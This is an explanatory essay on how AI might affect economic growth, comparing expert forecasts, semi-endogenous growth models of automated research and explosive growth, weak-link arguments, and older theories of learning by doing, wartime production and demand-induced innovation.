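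On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Yet the median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year to 2030, which is above the typical official and private forecast of 2.0 percent but close to the recent rate. The groups' forecasts for the late 2040s differed more.

| Group | People | Growth in 2045–49, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–49 after rapid progress |
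|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 401 | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

The economists' median forecast for TFP growth to 2030 was 1.2 percent a year, about 0.2 points above the recent rate and so at the low end of the OECD's new range. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario was 2.0 percent. In that scenario, they also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

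Economists explained their modest forecasts mainly by slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. They were far less sure about the rapid scenario, where the median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 percent to 7 percent.

Karger and colleagues then asked why the experts' long-run forecasts differed. Some of the spread came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is, but most came from disagreement about what it would do to the economy. This conflicts with Cunningham's argument that economists mostly share the same economic logic and disagree about whether highly capable AI will arrive.

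The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham compared published forecasts, each based on its own assumptions about AI, while the survey gave everyone the same descriptions of AI. Those descriptions also stop at 2030. Two people who both imagine rapid progress by then may still disagree about how AI improves over the next twenty years, and a forecast for 2050 would count that as a disagreement about economic effects.

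The sample is another reason for caution. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 147, or about 3 percent, finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited. The researchers corrected for experience and region, but could not correct for other traits that made people willing to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI.

### Does the method assume that AI stops improving?

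Cunningham's main criticism of the low forecasts is that many of them in effect assume AI stops improving. The three inputs describe particular systems at a particular time, so a forecaster who measures them once and multiplies them together for a ten-year forecast is estimating the value of existing AI as firms gradually adopt it.

The criticism is only partly fair to Acemoglu. The ratings he used to estimate the share of tasks AI can affect allow for expected improvements, including new software built on language models. He also tried adding larger savings from a study of programmers, or further falls in the price of AI chips, and his estimate rose only to about 0.9 percent. But his 27 percent saving comes from people who used the tools of 2023 or earlier, and his main estimate holds it constant. The OECD's highest scenario does include more capable AI, and Penn Wharton's savings grow over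 time.

The 2023 inputs are out of date, at least for programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI can complete half the time. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, reports METR's estimate that this length doubles about every seven months, and perhaps faster since 2024. At seven months per doubling, it would have grown more than sixtyfold between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and December 2026. AI agents now often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, which puts programming close to the survey's "slow" scenario for 2030, four years early.

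Software is an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can quickly check whether code works. AI adoption has also grown much more slowly than AI's abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

Because the inputs multiply, a large gain requires both better AI and wider use. If AI could do 50 percent of tasks instead of 20, with Acemoglu's other figures unchanged, the ten-year gain in TFP would be 1.7 percent, still less than 0.2 points a year. If firms also found AI profitable in 60 percent of those tasks and saved 25 percent of costs in each, the gain would be 7.5 percent, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate. The new inputs are invented, but they show how a forecaster can accept that AI has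 improved enormously and still expect modest growth if firms are slow to use it.

The best defence of Acemoglu's approach is that it makes forecasts easier to check. He described his assumptions as speculative and presented the method mainly as a way to discipline forecasts. Anyone who uses it to predict a 7 percent gain has to say how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save in each, and others can check those figures. A conditional estimate stays useful after its inputs go out of date because readers can replace them, but it is misleading to quote 0.66 percent as a prediction of what AI will do by 2034.

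However much AI lowers the cost of tasks, it raises the level of output, and growth falls back once firms have finished adopting it, as it does after a rise in the saving rate in the Solow model. Penn Wharton's forecast follows this pattern, with AI adding 1.5 percent to GDP by 2035 but only 3.7 percent by 2075. Aghion and Bunel also expect the extra growth to be temporary unless AI automates the production of new ideas as well.

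## Technology as the product of research, and AI that does the research

To work out what happens when AI produces new ideas, economists first need to explain how people produce them. Most start with Paul Romer's 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change*, which begins by distinguishing ideas from machines.

### Who pays for ideas

Economists call ideas "nonrival" because any number of people can use the same idea at once. An excavator can work on only one site at a time, but every crew in the world can use a better way of digging simultaneously. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, compares production with research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, because the new half can repeat what the old half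 does, whereas a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

Nonrivalry makes it hard to pay for research. Under perfect competition, prices fall until a firm's revenue just covers its labour and capital, which leaves nothing to fund research. Solow's model avoids the problem because technology improves without anyone paying for it. Romer assumed instead that a patent lets an inventor stop others from using a design, so the firm holding the patent can charge more than its production costs, and the profit pays for the research.

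In Romer's model, researchers invent new kinds of equipment, and the economy becomes more productive as the variety grows. Researchers can learn from all existing designs, so each becomes more productive as designs accumulate. Romer assumed that this effect is strong enough to make the growth rate of A proportional to the number of researchers, the kind of assumption that made Solow uneasy. Doubling the number of researchers would then permanently double the growth rate.

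*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, published by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 1992, presents a different version. New products replace old ones, as the light bulb replaced the candle, and an inventor earns a monopoly profit only until someone else invents something better. Suppose an innovation brings in $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. It would be worth $200 million if nobody could ever replace it, but with a 20 percent yearly chance of replacement it is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.20), or $40 million. Firms hire researchers until the expected value of one more researcher's discoveries equals the wage that person could earn in production.

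In this model, the growth rate is the size of each improvement multiplied by how often improvements arrive. If each improvement raises productivity by 10 percent and one arrives every five years on average, productivity grows by about 1.9 percent a year. More research speeds up growth but also shortens each inventor's monopoly, so established firms have a reason to obstruct new technology. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory.

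### Ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, pointed out in 1995 that these models did not fit the historical record. The number of researchers in rich countries had risen enormously, yet growth had not sped up. He proposed an equation that allows research to get harder:

growth of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is lower, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Romer's model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

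Suppose R grows at a steady rate n. Then R^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. If A grows more slowly than λn/β, the right-hand side of the equation rises and progress speeds up. If A grows faster than that, progress slows down. The growth rate therefore settles at

long-run growth of A = λn/β

A one-time increase in research raises growth only temporarily. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress at first, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A is 26 percent higher than it would have been and grows at its old rate. Extra saving works much the same way in the Solow model.

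Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Firms' decisions determine how much research takes place, but the share of people who work in research cannot rise forever, so in the long run n equals the population growth rate, which the model takes as given. If the population stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity for the whole US economy and for particular industries, and found that it had fallen nearly everywhere. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they estimated λ/β at about 1/3, which means that research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to raise A by 1 percent a year.

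The estimate gives only the ratio between λ and β, and the data cannot show whether both are high or both are low, as Trammell and Korinek note in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). If both are close to zero, ideas are not getting much harder to find, and extra researchers have made little difference because research has to proceed one step at a time. Adding a million AI systems to research would then help very little, whereas it would help a great deal if both are high.

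### When machines do the research

The supply of human researchers depends on the population, but the stock of machines grows with output. Suppose machines can take researchers' place, while people are still needed to produce everything else. Output is then roughly proportional to A times the number of workers, and so is the stock of machines. With a constant workforce, R rises in proportion to A, and Jones's equation becomes

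growth of A = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement in technology speeds up the next. Growth accelerates until, in the equation, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists and AI researchers call a singularity. If λ equals β, growth is steady even without population growth. If λ is smaller than β, growth still requires a growing population, and its long-run rate rises only from λn/β to λn/(β − λ).

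The outcome therefore depends on whether λ/β is above or below 1. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate for the whole economy is higher than that of Bloom and colleagues because they allowed for the average ability of researchers falling as the profession grew. This would not happen with AI, since a laboratory can run as many copies of its best system as it likes. Eth and Davidson found that the computation needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly.

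| Estimate | λ/β | Long-run growth with human researchers | Long-run growth with machine researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, Bloom and colleagues | 1/3 | 0.33n | 0.5n |
| Whole economy, Ekerdt and Wu | 3/5 | 0.6n | 1.5n |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson | above 1 | above n | accelerates without limit |
| Computer chips | about 5 | about 5n | accelerates without limit |

If the estimates for the whole economy are right, machines that only did research would not cause explosive growth. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, they would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of a percent to half a percent. The estimates for software and chips imply that such machines would cause explosive growth, at least within those industries. But these two estimates attribute all of an industry's progress to its own researchers, and chip makers have also benefited from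 advances elsewhere, so the true ratios are probably lower.

AI that does research could bring years of fast growth even if λ/β is below 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, close to the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months. With λ/β = 1/3, a tenfold rise in research effort would eventually make A more than twice as high as it would have been, before counting any feedback.

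Creative destruction could limit the acceleration. If competitors replaced the innovation in the earlier example after six months on average, it would be worth less than $5 million instead of $40 million, and few firms would pay much to develop it. In a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating part of the research process can even slow growth, because it shortens the monopoly that rewards the research that isn't automated. Cheaper research would offset some of this, because firms could still profit from developing less valuable innovations.

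Automating production has a more predictable effect. If machines could do all the work of making things, including more machines, the labour shortage that causes diminishing returns in the Solow model would disappear. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land and natural resources, which are in fixed supply, earn 5 percent of income. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then support output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent today. Labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

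### Two feedback loops

Better chips speed up software research, and better software helps engineers design chips, but the equations above treat technology as a single thing. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a semi-endogenous model with several research sectors, where advances in each sector can raise research productivity in the others. They call this the technological feedback loop. The economic feedback loop runs through income, because a more productive economy can afford more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

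Links between sectors can sustain acceleration that neither sector could sustain alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually improves software and chips by 0.6 percent each, and that AI systems do all the research, so a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises research effort by 1 percent. A 1 percent improvement in one sector alone would lead to a further improvement of only 0.6 percent in that sector. But if both improve by 1 percent, research effort rises by 2 percent and each sector then improves by another 1.2 percent, so each round of improvement is larger than the last.

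The economic loop depends on how much of production machines can do. A simpler version of the condition, from Trammell and Korinek, shows how. Let output be A·K^a, where A is now TFP and the workforce is constant. When A rises by 1 percent, output and capital both eventually rise by 1/(1 − a) percent. If machines do all the research, growth is explosive when

λ/(1 − a) > β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth does not explode if a is 1/3, roughly its present value, because the left-hand side is only 1.5. It explodes once a is above 2/3. Partial automation of the rest of the economy can therefore make growth explode even if research in general has steeply diminishing returns.

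Davidson and colleagues apply their condition in a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. They assume that AI fully automates software research and that other sectors are 5 percent automated. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. No real economy can have infinite output, so the result is best read as meaning that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating within that time. It is only as reliable as the assumption that a few years of unusually fast AI progress are a good guide to the long-run returns to research. Davidson and colleagues also find that the result holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation advances fast enough.

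Epoch AI built a larger model for exploring such cases, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It models how computing power improves AI and how AI takes over tasks, and combines these with a semi-endogenous growth model in which investment responds to returns and takes time and money to adjust. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and see how the simulated economy responds. Growth of 30 percent a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, would double output about every two and a half years. If a simulation reaches that rate, the result depends on the user's assumptions about computing, automation and research, and is not evidence that those assumptions are likely.

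### Weak links

The model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) also has AI doing research and increasing returns strong enough to make growth explode. Yet in their main simulation, from January 2026, output per person is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would be at a constant growth rate. The gains are this small mainly because of what they call weak links.

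They assume that production requires many tasks and that more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. A restaurant with unlimited free cooking still needs people to serve the food. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still gives finite output. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output rises by the factor

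(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinite free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3, 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and more than 200 percent if σ is 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate roughly.

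The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so people whose work AI has taken over add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain with σ = 0.3 would be about 78 percent instead of 19. The full simulation lets workers move, so this assumption affects the illustration but not the forecast.

History provides the main evidence for weak links. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen by anything close to that factor. Computers' share of national income has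 also stayed small, between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since the 1980s in Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), because falling prices cancelled out most of the growth in use. Jones adds that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, which fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The gain came from handing tasks over to machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But they asked ChatGPT when firms automated each task, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement would be 0.1 points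 instead of 3.6.

Their simulations give very different results under different assumptions about how fast machines will improve.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Past automation continues (January version) | Output per person 4 percent above trend in 2040, 19 percent in 2060 |
| The same, with AI also making research 25 percent more productive | 22 percent above trend after twenty years |
| Past automation continues (March version) | 13 percent above trend in 2060; growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
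| Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry (March version) | Growth near 10 percent a year by 2040; infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The explosion in the January version is slow because the feedback is not far above the threshold and growth starts at a low rate. Jones and Tonetti calculate that their model's overall feedback has a strength of 1.4, where anything above 1 produces an explosion. If growth starts at 1.4 percent a year, the time to infinite income is 1/((1.4 − 1) × 0.014), or about 178 years. The starting growth rate matters as much in this formula as the feedback's excess over 1, so an economy that started at 14 percent with the same feedback would get there in about 18 years. This helps to reconcile the 4 percent of Jones and Tonetti with the six years of Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation starts from the speed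 of recent AI progress.

The January version has three long-run cases, and output per person follows nearly the same path in all of them for the next 75 years. In one, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth ends up at half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, people keep a shrinking set of tasks that never quite disappears. In this model, how quickly AI takes over the next tasks therefore matters more for this century than whether it will ever do everything.

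### Objections to the slow version

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey considers the January version a reasonable account of how much past growth came from automation. But he doubts that it will change the mind of anyone who expects AI to transform the economy, because a growth economist could have built the model ten years earlier.

His most important objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas in practice firms would have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that slow down everything else. If nurses were the last scarce workers in a very rich economy, the reward for inventing a robot that could do their work would be enormous. A single stock also leaves no room for AI that specifically improves AI. The model by Davidson and colleagues includes that mechanism because it has separate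 research sectors.

Coey also questions using data from the past 40 years or more to set λ and β, since AI might change both. It could help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would lower β, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. He suggests adding a stock of "digital workers" that firms can build up by investing, because the main drag on growth in the model is that people improve slowly. He concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building models with them.

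When research becomes 25 percent more productive in the simulation, the gain after twenty years rises from 4 to 22 percent, so Coey's point about parameters matters a great deal. The computer-industry case, which appeared in the paper less than three weeks after his essay, goes much further. But neither shows that research can speed up progress on the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building, and an AI system that is superb at software research can't necessarily do either. Directed research helps only if it can make progress on those problems at a reasonable cost.

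Trammell's objection applies to the fast version as well. Every model discussed so far assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however large the effort already is. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers using today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test possible improvements, and several of these steps depend on earlier ones. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of the work at the same time.

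He therefore adds a limit to Jones's equation. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. The result depends on how fast those methods improve.

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for explosive growth still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
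- If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

In AI research, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. But they can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when machines replace human researchers. He still thinks a technological explosion is likely after research is automated, but he regards forecasts of its timing as incomplete.

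Hardly anyone has measured this limit. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording each group's progress over a fixed time. If a thousand agents do barely better than a hundred, the six-year result would need revising. The experiment would reveal little about research that needs laboratories, patients or factories, where waits are often longer.

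### Markets without a shortage of customers

Customers matter in all these models. In Aghion and Howitt's model, an innovation is worth the profit from selling it, so a larger market justifies more research. A drug company that can sell to a million patients will spend more on a cure than one that can sell to a thousand. Taken alone, this part of the theory suggests that demand drives technology.

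But in these models, supply determines the size of the market. Aghion and Howitt assume full employment, as Solow did, and in their model people consume everything the economy produces. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output is divided between consumption, investment and research, C + I + R = Y, and Y depends only on the available workers, machines and ideas. Fixed shares of Y go to investment and research, regardless of how much firms expect to sell.

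When households consume less, the freed resources go into research, just as they go into investment in the Solow model, so technology improves faster. If firms instead based their research budgets on expected sales, technology would still be endogenous, but the same fall in consumption could slow its progress.

These models assume full employment, so workers can always find a job at the going wage, though AI can make them much poorer. Demand in the models also keeps up with growing output, even when the labour share falls towards zero, because whatever the owners of machines do not consume becomes investment.

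Davidson and colleagues' economic loop depends most directly on firms selling all their output. Higher output has to raise income, and part of that income has to pay for more research. If firms could not sell the extra output, income would not rise and the loop would stop, while the technological loop between software and chips could continue as long as someone kept funding it.

Trammell and Korinek mention another way technology could depend on the rest of the economy. Research may need information that only real activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job and what goes wrong when customers use a product. In that case, even a vast number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to produce more.

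## Technology as the product of investment, learning and sales

Nicholas Kaldor thought that better technology reaches the economy largely as firms install equipment, make goods and try to fill orders. Other economists have traced progress to what people learn from production, to the sales that inventors expect, or to the cost of labour. All these accounts make technology endogenous without relying on research budgets alone. But some of them, including Kaldor's own first model, give no role to total spending.

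### New techniques inside new machines

A textile mill that buys a loom today gets a better loom than it could have bought ten years ago. In 1957 Kaldor expressed this observation as the technical progress function, an equation in which labour productivity growth depends on the growth of capital per worker. According to McCombie and Spreafico (2015), in *Kaldor's "Technical Progress Function" and the Verdoorn Law Revisited*, productivity grows a little even when capital per worker stays constant. Faster investment raises its growth, but with diminishing effect, because firms use the best ideas first and can absorb only so many at a time.

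Growth settles where productivity and capital per worker grow at the same rate. As Wulwick (1989), in *What Remains of the Growth Controversy?*, explains, the profit rate tends to rise when output grows faster than capital, and firms then invest more. When capital grows faster than output, the profit rate falls and they invest less. Near the resting point, a straight line approximates the curve:

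productivity growth = a + b × growth of capital per worker

Here a is a growth rate in percent a year (not the exponent on capital in the Solow model), and b lies between 0 and 1. When the two growth rates are equal, both are a/(1 − b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, productivity grows by 2 percent a year.

The straight-line version turned out to be the Solow model written in growth rates. Adding up the growth over time (integrating the equation) gives

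Y = C · e^(at) · K^b · L^(1−b)

where t is time and C is a constant. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas production function. TFP grows at rate a for reasons outside the model, and extra investment again has no effect on long-run growth. The economists Frank Hahn and James Meade pointed this out to Kaldor, who acknowledged the problem in a footnote in 1961.

The objection does not apply to the curved version, as Black showed in 1962. Suppose productivity grows by 1 percent in a year when capital per worker does not grow, by 2 percent when capital per worker grows by 2 percent, and by 2.6 percent when it grows by 4 percent. A country that adds 2 percent to capital per worker in each of two years raises its productivity by about 4 percent. A country that adds 4 percent in one year and nothing in the next ends up with the same capital per worker, but raises its productivity by only 3.6 percent.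 No production function can describe this, because output depends on when the country invested as well as on its current capital and workers. Uneven investment therefore leaves a country with lower productivity than steady investment would, even if average investment is the same.

Kaldor and James Mirrlees published another version in 1962, in which the productivity of newly installed machines depends on the growth of investment per worker. This avoids measuring the capital stock, which Kaldor thought impossible when machines keep changing. But when growth is steady, investment, capital and output all grow at the same rate, and the share of output that a country invests still has no effect on its long-run growth. McCombie and Spreafico agree with an earlier critic, Maurice Scott, that Kaldor cannot have intended this.

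Kaldor's 1957 model also assumes full employment, so a shortage of customers plays no part in it. Unlike in the Solow model, firms decide how much to invest. Saving adjusts to match because higher investment raises profits relative to wages, and people save a larger share of profits than of wages.

### Learning from production

The ironworks at Horndal in Sweden went fifteen years without new investment, yet its output per hour rose by about 2 percent a year. Kenneth Arrow used this case in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) to argue that people get better at production by producing. "Learning is the product of experience", he wrote, in a passage that Chodorow-Reich quotes in *Discussion* (2021).

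Aircraft makers already had a formula for this. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, concluded that the cost of building a given model of aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time a plant doubles the total number it has built. Wright's law, as economists now call it, is

cost per unit = C × (total units built so far)^(−w)

Wright's own figure was a fall of 20 percent per doubling, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. Every doubling takes more aircraft than the one before, so costs fall more and more slowly if output is constant. If output grows by 10 percent a year for a long time, costs fall by about 3 percent a year.

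Arrow built a model of the whole economy on this idea. He measured experience by all the machines the economy had ever built and assumed full employment. He also assumed that firms learn from one another, so each new machine incorporates everything learned so far. If each 1 percent of extra experience lowers the labour needed on new machines by w percent and the labour force grows at rate n, long-run output growth is n/(1 − w). With w = 1/3 and a labour force growing by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent and output per worker by 0.5 percent. If the labour force stops growing, productivity growth eventually fades. Learning makes technology endogenous in this model, but long-run growth still depends on growth in the labour force, much as it does in Jones's model of research.

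A falling cost curve is also weak evidence of learning. Suppose a product's cost falls by 3 percent a year because of advances elsewhere, and its makers learn nothing from production. Lower prices and a growing population raise sales by 6 percent a year. Costs then fall by half a percent for every 1 percent increase in cumulative production, so it looks as if learning cuts costs by 29 percent each time cumulative production doubles. A government that subsidised production to speed up learning would not make costs fall any faster.

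Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, explain why ordinary data rarely show whether costs fall because of experience or simply with time. Output of a successful product usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so total output to date rises almost as steadily as time passes, and statistical methods can't separate the two effects.

### What wartime factories learned

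War production avoids much of the problem because the armed forces ordered weapons in response to events on the battlefield, not because weapons had become cheaper. Orders also rose, levelled off and fell, so experience was less closely correlated with time. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build that many. In 1944 alone the aircraft industry built about twice that number.

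Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling more or less continuously, even while production was shrinking, as Wright's law predicts.

Lafond and colleagues collected three datasets on American war production and estimated how much of the fall in costs was associated with experience and how much with a steady trend over time.

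| Data | Fall in cost for each doubling of experience, trend allowed for | Share of the total fall that goes with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per unit, 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14 percent | About two-thirds |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 4 percent | About 40 percent |
| Contract prices by branch of the army | 7 percent | A little under half |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the conclusion that experience and an exogenous time trend each account for roughly half of the fall in costs. The hours data gave the most stable results. The effect of experience on contract prices disappears if each branch of the army has its own time trend, although the estimate is then too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The effect also varied widely between products, and some products' costs hardly responded to experience.

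The "exogenous" time trend covers every improvement that did not depend on experience with that particular product, including those from wartime research and lessons from other factories. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data to separate these sources. Since war spending also funded the research and the other factories' orders, some of the "exogenous" half may have come from demand too.

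In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) studied only aircraft, but in more detail. He found that plants with large orders had often begun to improve before the orders arrived, probably because the military favoured plants that were doing well. Older studies of wartime learning had therefore counted some of the improvement that attracted orders as a result of them.

To get around this, he used differences in demand between types of aircraft. Which plant got a fighter contract may well have depended on efficiency, but the choice between fighters and bombers depended on strategy. For each production line, he predicted demand from the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all other lines were making that month. His 2023 working paper covers 61 plants and 83 models. It measures output in aircraft, not dollars, so that higher prices aren't counted as higher productivity, and it adjusts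 for how many shifts a plant worked.

An extra 1 percent of demand raised TFP by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was twice as large in plants that had been using their equipment most intensively at the start of the war. Plants with spare capacity could use it to meet new orders, but plants already at capacity had to find better methods. They switched from building almost by hand to using production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki concludes that learning doesn't happen passively through doing.

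Car makers had used production lines for decades, so demand spread a known technique to a young industry whose average plant dated from 1934. This supports the idea that sales affect adoption. It is weaker evidence about invention, although the busiest plants that built the most aircraft also took out more patents in the decade after the war. Ilzetzki compared plants with one another, so his estimate does not directly measure how total spending affects a whole economy. The customer was also unusual in that it needed aircraft urgently and generally covered the makers' costs.

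The two wartime studies differ on whether the gains last. Lafond and colleagues found that past production lowered costs and that the current month's output made almost no difference. In Ilzetzki's data, the effect of past production fades quickly once he accounts for current production, though he warns that the two are nearly impossible to separate. If the gains come from experience, a short boom leaves factories permanently better, but if they come from current orders, much of the gain disappears when the orders stop.

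### Inventing for a market

Inventors also respond to expected sales. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler compared American patents with spending on the goods they improved. Patents on railway equipment rose and fell with investment in railways, usually a little later. Industries that bought more machinery attracted more patents on that machinery, roughly in proportion. Inventors kept patenting better horseshoes until cars replaced horses. Schmookler concluded that science determines which inventions are possible, while the size of the market largely determines which of them people pursue.

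David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg criticized this "demand-pull" view in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). They argued that many studies confused demand with need. People wanted a cure for bacterial infections for centuries, but nobody could supply one before scientists understood bacteria. They also distinguished a rise in what people will buy at a given price from a rise in sales caused by a lower price. If a better engine makes rail travel cheaper, more people travel, railways buy more equipment and inventors patent more improvements. Sales and patents rise together in this case because of an earlier invention.

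Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this objection in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using changes in market size that drug companies had not caused. Different age groups need different medicines, so as the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the American market shrank for some kinds of drug and grew for others. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 percent larger potential market brought 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that kind. That seems too large to be a general rule. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), used sales in many countries and also found that a larger market brings more new drugs, but they put the increase at only about a quarter of a percent.

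This is good evidence about the direction of research, but research-driven growth models predict the same thing. An ageing population can move chemists from acne to heart disease without increasing the number of chemists. The demand-led account requires a rise in total sales to increase total research or speed up its use, and studies that compare one kind of drug with another can't show that.

### Scarce labour

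The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves whatever has become expensive. If wages rise faster than the price of machines, firms look for ways to use fewer workers. Wilfred Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to cut total costs, regardless of whether the savings come from wages or machines.

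Charles Kennedy answered him in *Induced Bias in Innovation and the Theory of Distribution* (1964). Kennedy assumed that firms choose whichever available improvement lowers total costs most. For example, one research project might cut labour per unit of output by 3 percent, while another might cut labour by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent. If wages make up two-thirds of costs and capital the rest, the first project lowers total costs by 2 percent and the second by 1.7 percent, so firms choose the first, which saves more labour. If wages make up half of costs, the savings are 1.5 and 2 percent, so firms choose the second.

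In this theory, the labour share influences the direction of technical progress, which in turn changes the labour share. When machines are a poor substitute for people, labour-saving progress lowers the labour share, which weakens the incentive for more of it. The process settles at constant shares, with progress that only makes labour more effective, as the Solow model assumes when it multiplies L by A. *Directed Technical Change and Capital Deepening* (Schlicht, 2015) reaches the same form of progress by putting Kaldor's technical progress function into Solow's model. But Kennedy did not explain where the menu comes from or who pays for the projects on it. His theory explains the direction of progress but leaves its pace exogenous.

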